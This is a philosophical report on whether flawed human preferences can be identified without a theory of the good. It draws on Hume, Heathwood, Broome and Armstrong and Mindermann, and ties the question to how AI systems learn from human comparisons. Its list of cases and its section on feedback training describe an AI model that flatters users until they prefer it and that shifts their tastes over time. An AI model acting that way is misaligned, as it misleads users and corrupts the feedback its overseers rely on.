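# Can defective human preferences be identified without a theory of the good?

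## The question and the cases that test an answer

A defective preference is one that should not be taken at face value. People may want something because they are misinformed, have never had anything better, are addicted, or have been manipulated. Doctors, parents, economists and now the developers of AI systems have to decide when to act on what a person wants and when to discount it, and philosophers disagree about what could entitle them to discount it. One answer, which goes back to Aristotle, is that nobody can recognise a defective preference without knowing what a good human life is, just as nobody can recognise a diseased heart without knowing what hearts do. The rival answer, which draws on David Hume, is that a person's own beliefs and attitudes are the only standard for judging their preferences.

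### Preferences, desires and theories of the good

A preference ranks one option or state of affairs above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, where "subjective" means that it belongs to somebody. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone. If he were right, it would make little sense to say that someone chose something she did not really prefer. In this report, preferences are states of mind, and choices are evidence of them.

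A desire, by contrast, can have a single object. A basic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives an example of an instrumental desire: wanting to turn on a CD player only to hear a band. Instrumental desires are easy to criticise because they depend on a belief about what leads to what, and the desire loses its point if that belief is false. Basic desires don't depend on such a belief, and most of the hard cases concern them.

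In this report, a theory of the good is a general account of what makes a human life go well that does not depend on what the person wants. This is narrower than a theory of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as an account of whatever is ultimately good for a person. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Objective list theories, which name goods such as knowledge and friendship, are theories of the good in this sense. Desire-satisfaction theories are not, because they hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's basic desires are satisfied. Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, is a theory of the good unless pleasure is simply an experience that the person wants to be having, in which case hedonism too depends on what people want.

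Some philosophers combine the families. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes theories on which a thing benefits a person only if she has a favourable attitude to it and it is objectively valuable. Such a theory handles defective desires easily, but only because it includes a claim about objective value. The open question is whether a good-free standard, meaning a test that people can state and apply without a theory of the good, could also identify defective desires.

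### Six cases

A proposed standard has to give some verdict on each of these cases, even if the verdict is that nothing is wrong.

- A thirsty man wants to drink from a river. He does not know that the water is polluted and will make him ill.
- A gifted man wants only to count blades of grass in parks and on trimmed lawns. He knows what else he could do with his life, and he is calm and consistent.
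- An addict wakes each morning with an overwhelming desire for a drug that is free and never runs out. Taking it gives him no pleasure, missing it makes him suffer, and he would rather not have the desire.
- A woman who has never had enough food, schooling or say in her own affairs is content, and wants no more than she has.
- A pill removes a person's difficult desires, such as the desire to write a great novel, and puts easy ones in their place. She then satisfies those every day.
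- An AI assistant praises whatever its user writes, and the user comes to prefer it to an honest one.

Heathwood takes the river example from the philosopher Thomas Carson and includes it in a longer list of allegedly defective desires. The grass-counter example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the addict example is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

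The cases do not all carry the same weight as evidence. Hardly anyone thinks the man at the river should drink, so a standard that finds nothing wrong with his preference to drink has obviously failed. People disagree about the grass-counter even when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being calls the case philosophical "bedrock", since some people will hold that counting grass is the best life for him if he really is informed and free of neurosis. A standard that accepts the grass-counter's preference has therefore not obviously failed.

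### Four complaints

People who call a preference defective may be making any of four complaints, and arguments often go wrong because the two sides have different complaints in mind.

People who call a preference defective may mean that it is irrational, because it clashes with the person's other preferences or depends on a belief she has no good reason to hold. Or they may mean that satisfying it does not benefit her, which is how Heathwood defines a defective desire. A preference can have one of these defects without the other. The grass-counter may reason perfectly well and still, according to his critics, waste his life. Someone else may have an irrational preference and, by luck, benefit from satisfying it.

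A different complaint is that the preference is not the person's own. Someone may say this of a want produced by brainwashing or a relentless sales campaign, even if the thing wanted is harmless. Heathwood doubts that the complaint adds anything. He can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires, so that satisfying it may leave her less satisfied overall. This account works well for an impulsive purchase that exceeds the household budget. It works less well for the pill, which removes the desires that the new ones would have conflicted with. Anyone who still thinks the new desires are not hers needs another account of what makes a desire one's own, perhaps one that considers how she came to have it.

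The last complaint is that the preference is immoral. Heathwood discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who gets what he wants. Heathwood thinks that the terrorist is well off and that this is part of what outrages us. Someone who rejects that verdict can still accept that whether a desire is wicked is a separate question from whether satisfying it benefits the person. This report covers the first three complaints, and immorality only where a theory ties it to them, as Aristotle's does by making virtue part of a person's own good.

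Heathwood also separates defects of welfare from defects of virtue, dignity and achievement. He argues that the grass-counter's life scores badly on achievement, but that it does not follow that the man is badly off, and that we would probably harm him by stopping him. An obvious objection is that this leaves too much out of welfare, since most people who want a good life for their children want more for them than contentment. Heathwood replies that they do want more, but that the extra things they want are not welfare. Much of the disagreement about pointless desires is over whether he has discovered something about welfare or only chosen how to use the word.

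### Three readings of "without"

Whether someone can find a defect without a theory of the good also depends on how much "without" excludes.

On the strict reading, the standard may not use any evaluative premise. It may use facts about what the person believes, what is true, what she ranks above what, and how she would rank things if she learned more. The informed desire theory is meant to meet this requirement. It holds that the best life for a person is the one she would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts. The word "non-evaluative" is there to exclude claims about the good from what she learns. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports a suspicion that the theory relies on such claims anyway. Full information might not stop the grass-counter from wanting to count grass, and those who are sure that it would may be assuming, without noticing, that an ideally informed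 person loses any desire for things that are not worth having.

Taken literally, the strict reading cannot work. To call a preference defective is to criticize it, and facts alone don't support a criticism without a norm that connects them to it. The reading becomes worth discussing if it allows the norms that already govern belief and inference, such as the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence, but excludes every premise about what is good or bad for anyone.

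The piecemeal reading allows particular judgements of value, such as that chronic hunger is bad for a person, and rules out only a general theory. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) comes close to this position. Scanlon holds that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations contribute to well-being, but he denies that this amounts to a theory, because a theory would have to explain what unifies such goods and how to compare them. He expects that nobody will ever produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being objects that he has already said what unifies the goods, since he counts them all as parts of well-being, and that his view could be developed to help people choose between them.

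We can easily judge that hunger is bad for the contented woman. But to judge whether her lack of schooling is bad enough to outweigh her contentment, we have to compare the two, and such comparisons begin to require something more like a theory than a list of separate judgements.

On the background reading, a theory of the good justifies the test but is not part of it. Suppose a hospital disregards any wish that a patient formed while someone was deceiving him. A nurse can apply this rule without any opinion about the good life. The person who wrote the rule might defend it by saying that living by one's own informed reflection is part of a good life, and some objective list theorists do put autonomy on their lists. The theory then explains why anyone should care about the defects that the rule picks out, but it does not define them.

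Under these readings, the answer can be both yes and no for the same case. If the woman's contentment involves no false belief and no inconsistency, the strict reading gives no grounds for complaint against it, but adding one modest premise about hunger does. The addict's own wish to be rid of his craving gives a test that anyone can apply without a view of the good. But we still need a reason why that wish should outrank the craving, since both are his. If the best reason is that self-government is part of a good life, then people can identify the defect without a theory of the good but cannot fully justify the verdict without one. Any test that meets the strict demand also meets the piecemeal one, but meeting either demand does not settle where the test's authority comes from.

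### Three approaches

Aristotelian ethics starts from the kind of creature a human being is. In the function argument, Aristotle identifies a thing's good through its characteristic activity. For human beings this is the exercise of reason, so the human good lies in exercising reason well, in accordance with the virtues. Aristotle calls such a life *eudaimonia*, which many translators now render as "flourishing". On this view, we want things because we think them good, and we can be wrong about that, so a preference can be corrupt even if it is informed, stable and wholehearted. Some modern Aristotelians base the standard on natural goodness, the idea that a living thing can be sound or defective as a member of its species. A long-standing objection to the function argument is that it conflates being a good specimen of humanity with having a life that is good for oneself.

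Post-Humean views in ethics follow Hume in holding that values depend on the attitudes of those who value, and that reason alone sets no final ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences explains, the simplest form of this position allows a preference to be criticised only if it is inconsistent with others or derives from other preferences through a false belief. Reason cannot otherwise criticise basic desires. A common defence is that beliefs are meant to fit the world, so the world can show them to be wrong, whereas desires are meant to make the world fit them. Many philosophers in this tradition want further grounds for criticising the addict's preferences, and they look for these in the addict himself, either in what he would want if he knew more or in his preferences about his own preferences. The approach also draws on a widespread conviction that nothing can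 be good for someone if it would not appeal to them under any conditions.

The preference-based approach developed in economics and decision theory. Economists turned to preferences partly because pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. Mathematicians then showed that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, they can be represented by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The axioms don't limit what a person may prefer, so a consistent grass-counter has a utility function just as anyone else with consistent preferences does. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this tradition into research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They call the result preferentism, a cluster of assumptions: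 that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They criticise it partly on the grounds that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

### How AI systems learn what people want

Developers cannot write down everything people want from an AI assistant, so they infer much of it from human judgements. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward function, a scoring rule adjusted until it gives higher scores to the answers people tended to choose. They then train the system to produce answers that score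 well. The method is so useful because the scoring rule also applies to answers nobody has compared.

The fitting step needs an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random slips but are more likely to pick an answer the more they prefer it. Over many comparisons, random slips largely average out, but weaknesses that people share do not. If people regularly pick the answer that flatters them, flattery gets the same high score whether they value it or merely fall for it.

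Defective preferences matter more when an AI system is trained on them than when they lead to a single bad choice. A friend asked to fetch water from the polluted river can refuse and explain why. A system trained only on human comparisons satisfies whatever preferences it has learned, for every user, unless its developers add another standard, and they then have to decide where that standard should come from. The system can also change what people want. After a year of praise from an assistant, a writer may find honest criticism intolerable, and her next comparisons will record that preference like any other.

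## Preferences that rest on false beliefs or contradict one another

The man at the polluted river wrongly believes that the water is safe. Pointing this out doesn't require a view about the good life, and neither, it seems, does objecting to someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. If any defective preferences can be identified without a theory of the good, these should be among them.

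### Hume on passion and reason

Hume gives the classic statement of such a standard in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 2, part 3, section 3). By a "passion" he means a desire or an emotion. He argues that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything, so they can't themselves be true or false. Because reason concerns truth and falsehood, a passion can be contrary to reason only when it rests on a false judgement. Hume thinks this happens in two ways. Someone may fear, hope for or want a thing that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end because he is wrong about causes and effects.

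Hume objects to preferences only when they rest on false beliefs. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Hume's best-known examples: a man may, without offending against reason, care more about a scratch on his finger than about the whole world, and he may prefer what he admits is the lesser good for him. Hume adds that even when a passion rests on a false judgement, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable. In the case of the man at the river, the fault lies in his belief about the water, not in his thirst.

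Hume expected passions to give way as soon as people saw their error, but often they don't. Many people know that flying is safe and still dread it. Since they hold no false belief about the danger, Hume's standard gives no ground for criticising the dread. Similarly, a user may prefer an AI assistant that praises everything he writes. His preference rests on a false belief if he holds it because he thinks the praise is accurate, but if he knows that it is flattery and enjoys it, he makes no mistake that Hume would recognise.

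Scholars dispute whether this was Hume's whole view. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, traces to book 2 of the *Treatise* the idea, now common in economics, that acting rationally is simply satisfying one's desires efficiently, whatever they are. She also reports that many Hume scholars deny that he held it. Whatever Hume's view was, the standard itself meets even the strict reading of "without a theory of the good", because applying it only requires comparing a person's beliefs with the facts.

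Whether a belief is false depends on the facts, not on what the person had reason to believe, so a false belief can make a preference a bad guide to a person's interests without making the person irrational. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) gives the example of brushing his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believes that this protects them. His dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the option that is worse for him, although he had a good reason for his belief.

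Broome also describes a case in which people prefer something worse, but nobody can identify a false belief behind the preference. A river will soon flood one side of a valley, and nobody knows which. Engineering works would prevent the flood and leave all the farmers modestly prosperous after tax. Without the works, half the farmers would be ruined and the other half would grow rich because their competitors were gone. Every farmer optimistically thinks the river will probably flood the other side, so they all oppose the works. Broome stipulates that none of them is irrational or ill informed, and that there is no objectively correct probability for them to get wrong.

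Suppose ruin counts as 0, modest prosperity as 60 and riches as 100, on a scale that reflects the farmers' own preferences. A farmer who gives herself an 80% chance of escaping expects 80 without the works, and prefers that to a certain 60 with them. But if the left side has an 80% chance of escaping, the right side has a 20% chance and can expect only 20. No single estimate of the odds makes going without the works better for both sides, so on any estimate at least one side prefers what is worse for it by its own ranking. We can know this without a theory of the good. To say which side, we need our own estimate of the odds, which the farmers on that side could reasonably reject.

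### When getting what one wants is bad overall

Hume's test is about the person's reasoning. Heathwood asks whether getting what one wants makes one better off, and he answers with a very simple desire-satisfaction theory. The theory is "actualist", meaning that it counts the desires a person actually has and ignores those she would have if she were better informed. Each basic desire adds its intensity to her welfare if she gets what she wants, and subtracts it if she doesn't. Her welfare over a life is the sum. Defective desires look fatal to this theory, and Heathwood puts the objection in three lines:

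1. There are defective desires, which are desires whose satisfaction does not make the person better off.
2. If the actualist theory is true, there are no defective desires.
3. So the actualist theory is false.

Heathwood replies that "defective" can mean two things, and that neither meaning makes both premises true. Something is intrinsically bad for a person if a life that contains it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. Something is bad for her all things considered if her life would have been better without it, counting all its effects. On the actualist theory, getting what one wants is never intrinsically bad, but it is often bad all things considered, because it can frustrate many other desires. If a defective desire is one whose satisfaction is bad all things considered, the second premise is false. If it is one whose satisfaction is intrinsically bad, Heathwood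 denies the first premise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the desire of the man at the river to quench his thirst has an intensity of 8, and that the illness would frustrate desires with a combined intensity of 30, such as the desires to sleep, work and be free of nausea.

| | He drinks | He does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | +8 | −8 |
| Total before any illness | +8 | −8 |
| Illness | −30 | 0 |
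| Total | −22 | −8 |

Drinking leaves him worse off by 14, so the theory gives the verdict everyone wants. It also explains why drinking can look attractive. Until he falls ill, he is better off having drunk, and Heathwood thinks this is correct, since a quenched thirst is not bad in itself. Drinking is a mistake only if the illness lowers his welfare by more than 16. If it lowered his welfare by 10, he would end up at −2 rather than −8 and would do better to drink. A desperately thirsty person who expected only a mild illness might well agree.

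Hume's test and Heathwood's give the same result for the man at the river, but different results when we change the story. If he knows the water is polluted and drinks anyway, he has no false belief for Hume to criticise, yet he is still worse off by 14. If he wrongly thinks the water will cure his arthritis, and it turns out to be clean and refreshing, his mistake about means does him no harm.

The two tests also differ in what they assume. A doctor could fill in the table above using only facts about what the man wants and what the water will do to him. But she can conclude that drinking is bad for him only if she also assumes that people are better off when they get more of what they want. That assumption is evaluative, so Heathwood's test fails the strict reading of "without", even though a desire-satisfaction theory is not a theory of the good.

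Heathwood treats several other kinds of desire the same way, such as a patient's desire to avoid the drill when he knows he needs a filling. If he stays home, he frustrates his later desires to eat what he likes and to be free of toothache, so the desire is defective all things considered. If he were certain to die just after the appointment, he would be right to skip it. Hume would not call him unreasonable for knowingly preferring his lesser good. Heathwood can say the man harms himself, because the theory counts later desires as fully as present ones, whether or not he cares about them now.

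Poor taste can also make a person worse off. A person who wants only background music and mashed potatoes may grow bored with them and have nothing else to enjoy, while his twin, who has learned to love Mozart and fine cooking, has desires that are more intense and last longer. But Heathwood notes that someone who will never afford concerts or expensive dinners is probably better off keeping his cheap tastes.

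Advertising creates a different problem, because people often stop wanting the advertised thing soon after they get it. Heathwood requires the desire and its object to overlap in time, so getting a gadget one no longer wants does not satisfy a desire. If the buyer is still pleased with his purchase and can afford it, Heathwood concludes that he is better off for having it, whatever the advertiser did to him. The overlap requirement therefore excludes only wants that fade, not those that a skilled advertiser or an effective piece of software can sustain.

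### Desires that frustrate nothing else

The remaining cases are harder for Heathwood because critics think something is wrong with the desires even when they have no bad effects on the person. G. E. Moore imagined a world of people who care nothing for beauty or affection and who fully satisfy their strongest desires by living a life of bestiality. Moore used a scene like this against hedonism, and critics have used it against desire theories. Heathwood distinguishes three claims they might find absurd: that such a world would be good, that we ought to bring it about, and that the people in it would be well off. His theory implies only the third, which he accepts. He gives the same verdict on the contented terrorist and, more mildly, on the grass-counter.

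Heathwood asks what it could mean to call a desire "pointless". It can't mean that the desired activity fails as a means to something else, because the person wants it for its own sake. It can't mean "bad", since throwing a ball against a wall all day harms nobody. Nor can it mean "morally neutral", since playing the piano is also morally neutral but isn't pointless. That leaves "lacking in excellence", which Heathwood does not consider a defect of welfare.

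The music lovers are the clearest test case. The twins spend an hour in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music and the other listening to a Mozart concerto on headphones. They want what they are hearing equally strongly and enjoy it equally. Heathwood's theory implies that they are equally well off for that hour, and he asks what reason anyone could give for disagreeing. A critic could reply that Mozart is more worth wanting, but that is a claim about the value of the music, and so belongs to a theory of the good. Roughly the same is true of all the desires in this group. Once we stipulate that a desire is informed and frustrates no other desire, we can criticize only what it is a desire for.

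People can also want to be badly off. Heathwood takes an example from Richard Kraut, in which a man punishes himself for past crimes by taking a dull and exhausting job. He gets what he wants and is miserable. Heathwood points out that being bored means wanting to be doing something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. These must outweigh his one satisfied desire, or he would not be badly off. A desire to be badly off is therefore necessarily defective, all things considered.

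The reply leads to a paradox, which Heathwood sets out himself. Suppose that the man has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, which give him a total of −6, and a desire of intensity 10 that his welfare be negative. If his welfare is negative, that desire is satisfied and his total rises to +4. But then his welfare is not negative, so the desire is frustrated and the total falls below zero again. Heathwood answers that desires produce such paradoxes on any theory of welfare, as when someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. That is true, but a hedonist can still work out how well off the man is from how much pleasure and pain he feels, while on Heathwood's theory this can't be worked out until the paradox is solved.

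Many philosophers reject these verdicts. Robert Adams calls the problem of defective desires the gravest disadvantage of the actualist theory, and James Griffin finds the objection overwhelming. Heathwood also thinks the theory is probably false, but because it counts desires about things remote from the person's own life, such as a wish that a stranger on a train should do well. His paper does not discuss Parfit's addict, who is awkward for a theory that simply adds up satisfactions, because each morning's dose satisfies an intense desire and the supply never fails. A defender could count the addict's wish to be rid of the craving against the drug, but if the craving is stronger, taking the drug still gives more satisfaction overall.

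### Preferences that go round in a circle

Inconsistency seems to be a defect that can be identified from a person's preferences alone, whereas every criticism so far has depended on a fact that she gets wrong or a harm that follows. Broome's chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that rationality does not restrict preferences at all, from moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are. Moderate Humeans accept the means-end constraint that if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no preference between the actions themselves, you should prefer the first action. They also accept the consistency constraints of decision theory, the best known of which is transitivity.

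Preferences are transitive if, whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has intransitive preferences. Philosophers often argue that this is a mistake by imagining a trader who offers her one swap at a time. Starting with coffee, she pays a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for water, and a third to swap the water for coffee. She ends up with the drink she started with and three pennies fewer. The argument's only assumption is that she would rather keep her money.

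Transitivity can show that a set of preferences contains a fault, but not where it is. The tea drinker can become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences, and consistency gives her no reason to reverse one rather than another. This seriously limits the use of transitivity in deciding which of a person's preferences to discount. Broome goes further and argues that a Humean cannot even establish that there is a fault.

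His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains this apparent circle by saying that he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but that there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, depending on what he turns down, which makes four options in all. His ranking of the four is transitive, with home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and then home instead of mountaineering.

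Maurice's defence is not obviously a trick. Mamou compares it with an example of the economist Amartya Sen's. A guest takes a large apple rather than an orange and an orange rather than a small apple, but, when the choice is between the two apples, politely leaves the large one for her host. Nobody would accuse her of irrationality, because taking the large apple from someone who would otherwise have had it is a different thing from taking it when the host gets the orange. The trouble is that anyone with circular preferences can make the same move. As Mamou reconstructs it, Broome's argument runs roughly as follows:

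1. Rational preferences are transitive. The moderate Humean accepts this.
2. Maurice's preferences seem to violate transitivity, but they don't if we describe his options more finely.
3. We can remove any violation in this way, since every option differs in some respect according to what the person gave up for it.
4. So if any difference may count, transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we have to rule that some differences do not count. We can say that two options are the same unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we can allow that they are different and require the person to be indifferent between them.
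6. Both rules forbid certain preferences taken singly, and a Humean cannot accept that.
7. So the moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

The fifth step matters most for this report's question. If Broome is right, nobody can apply even transitivity without first deciding which differences are worth caring about. That looks like a judgement of value, but it need not be a theory of the good. Someone can say that the colour of the ticket gives Maurice no reason to prefer one trip to another, and that cowardice might, without a general account of a good life. Consistency would therefore still be a good-free standard on the piecemeal reading, but not on the strict one.

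### Who decides which differences count?

Maurice's defence requires a further preference that does not appear in the numbered argument. If he ranks home instead of Rome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home instead of mountaineering, then transitivity requires him to prefer home instead of Rome to home instead of mountaineering. He can never act on this preference, because nobody can offer him a choice between two ways of staying at home that differ only in what else was on offer. But he may not have this preference. If he doesn't care whether he looks like a coward, he is indifferent between the two, and his preferences are still intransitive.

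In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier used this point to defend the moderate Humean. He proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two options compare, or whether he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle. If Maurice hadn't noticed, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering.

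Mamou shows that this test is too narrow. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reasons are as good as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test, because she prefers skiing to any version of staying at home. The option she values differently depending on the alternative is Rome. One could widen the test to cover every pair of redescribed options, but Mamou thinks it implausible to expect people to go through so many imaginary choices before they can defend their preferences. That seems too pessimistic, because Mauricette only has to answer questions about the difference she relies on, which is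 whether she minds being in Rome when she could have been at home.

Mamou replies in the journal *Topoi* that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Anyone who applies the theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. If "home" covers everything relevant to Maurice about staying at home, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational. If it leaves out cowardice, we have described his problem wrongly. He cannot claim that both descriptions are complete. On Mamou's view, moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences among options that someone has already described, so it neither permits nor forbids any way of describing them, and the sixth step of Broome's argument fails. Philip Pettit had argued earlier that decision theory alone cannot determine when two options are the same, and thought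 that our everyday understanding of people's motives supplies what is missing. Mamou would prefer a separate theory of how to represent a decision.

One might hope to avoid the problem with a more flexible theory. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. For staying at home, the formula is:

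desirability of home = (desirability of home without cowardice × probability of no cowardice if he stays) + (desirability of home with cowardice × probability of cowardice if he stays)

Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 8, mountaineering 3 and home with cowardice 0. Home is then worth 10 when the alternative is Rome, because there is no chance that staying home is cowardly, and 0 when the alternative is mountaineering, because staying home is then certain to be cowardly. The formula explains his choices, but only because we have already accepted that cowardice matters to him. Mamou also concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not determine which features belong in the description.

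This answers Broome only in part. Mamou is right that transitivity has force once the description is fixed, and that decision theory alone does not refute the moderate Humean. But Broome was worried about who fixes the description. If Maurice has the final say over it, he can escape every charge of inconsistency by naming another difference, and transitivity is as empty as Broome said. Mamou concedes that his paper leaves open whether an argument against Humeans might succeed at the stage of fixing the description.

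The better answer for the Humean is to combine Mamou's idea with Dreier's. There is a fact about what Maurice cares about, and he can be wrong or dishonest about it. If he has never minded looking timid in front of anyone, and first mentions cowardice when somebody points out the circle in his preferences, we have grounds for thinking that he made the concern up. We can reach that conclusion without deciding whether cowardice is worth minding. The Humean can therefore reject step six, because she can refuse to count a difference on the ground that the person doesn't care about it, rather than that nobody should. This test won't fault a person who sincerely cares about the colour of the ticket, which Broome would regard as a drawback of being a Humean.

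Choices alone are not enough evidence, since Maurice's would be the same whether he was proud or merely muddled. Mamou discusses a well-known experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The outcomes are the same, so researchers usually call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes being saved and not dying are the same thing to the people choosing. The assumption is plausible, and researchers can check it by showing people both descriptions side by side and asking whether they see a difference that matters to them. Anyone who says no has preferences that conflict by his own standards, though he still has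 to decide whether to take the gamble.

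## Separating mistakes from preferences in observed behaviour

We can ask Maurice whether he is proud or muddled. But economists who evaluate policies and researchers who train AI systems often have only records of people's choices, and have to infer which ones were mistakes.

### The noisy chooser

Machine-learning researchers usually turn the assumption that people are noisily rational into a formula, called Boltzmann rationality after a similar one in physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it as

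P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here c is one of the available choices, P(c) is the probability that the person makes it, and U(c) is the utility of the result, which is higher the more she wants it. E is the expected value, the average over the ways the choice might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the actual probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what she most wants. If β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the option with the highest expected utility.

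Suppose Joe chooses between fruit and cake in a cafeteria, and the fruit is always worth 2 to him. The cake is worth 2 when it is fresh and 0 when it is stale, and it is stale half the time, so its expected utility is 1. If β is 1, the exponentials of the expected utilities are 7.39 for fruit and 2.72 for cake, and Joe takes fruit with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%. If β is 3, he takes it 95% of the time. Researchers also run the calculation backwards. If they see Joe take fruit at 73% of lunches and assume that β is 1, they conclude that fruit is worth 1 more to him than cake.

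Now suppose the cafeteria moves the cake to the front of the counter, where Joe notices it first, and he takes cake at 73% of lunches. What he wants from lunch hasn't changed, but the same calculation now puts the value of cake to him at 1 more than that of fruit. Observing another thousand lunches would only make the researchers more confident of the wrong answer. As with raters who fall for flattery, the error is always in the same direction, so anyone who relies on the formula will count the effect of the display as part of what Joe wants.

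Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two remedies. Researchers could add known biases to the model one at a time, but they would miss any that psychologists haven't discovered. Or they could build a system that learns people's biases and preferences together from the same behaviour. That would be more general, but a mathematical result poses an obstacle.

### One choice, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation wouldn't help. They model this behaviour as the output of a "planner", p, which acts on a reward function, R, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer has to infer both p and R from the behaviour.

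She can't do it, because many pairs produce the same behaviour. Take a single lunch at which the cake is at the front and Joe takes it. Each row of this table explains what he did:

| Value of fruit to Joe | Value of cake to Joe | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | He takes what he wants most |
| 0 | −1 | He takes what he wants least |
| 0 | 0 | He takes cake, whatever he wants |
| 1 | 0 | He takes whatever is at the front |

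In the second row, Joe perfectly thwarts his own wants. An explanation like this is always available, because the behaviour stays the same if we reverse every value in the reward function and also make the planner seek what it used to avoid. The third row is more general. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore its reward function.

Moving the cake to the back wouldn't settle whether Joe's choice was a mistake, even if he then took the fruit. That would show that he doesn't just want cake, but he might want whichever food is at the front and be perfectly rational in pursuing it, which is the kind of redescription that Maurice used. His choices would also be the same if he hated whatever is at the front and always acted against his own wishes.

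The natural reply is that these explanations are absurdly contrived, and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A program for any pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
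2. The absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. "Joe wants nothing, and this is what he does" takes only a description of what he does and a few more instructions. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more. It must specify exactly how biased Joe is, and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what she will pay for something. A full account would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
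4. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair takes only a few instructions, so its double is about as simple as it is.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal evidence. For example, people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. The other steps require only a programming language in which operations like reversal are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, though someone could invent one that doesn't. The fourth step is a problem even without the third, because a preference for simplicity would barely favour the sensible explanation over its exact opposite, even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all.

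The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two scientific theories that make all the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But the choice between two explanations of Joe's behaviour matters even if they make the same predictions, because an assistant trying to help him should bring him cake if one is true and keep it away from him if the other is.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision might show whether it was a mistake or reflected a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has such a strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money, and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he does.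 The two aims are opposites, but either could lead her to call. If we could see that she works out the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, we would conclude that she wants the money. But nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, and we would first have to know that the part of her thinking we call "odds of winning" really represents her odds of winning.

### Which assumptions are enough?

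Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions" and present their result as an instance of Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". That framing is misleading here, because what Joe wants is a fact about Joe, just as what he eats is. The result shows that we can't infer what he wants from his behaviour alone, but it doesn't follow that we must know what he ought to want. Whether the extra assumptions are claims about the good depends on what they are.

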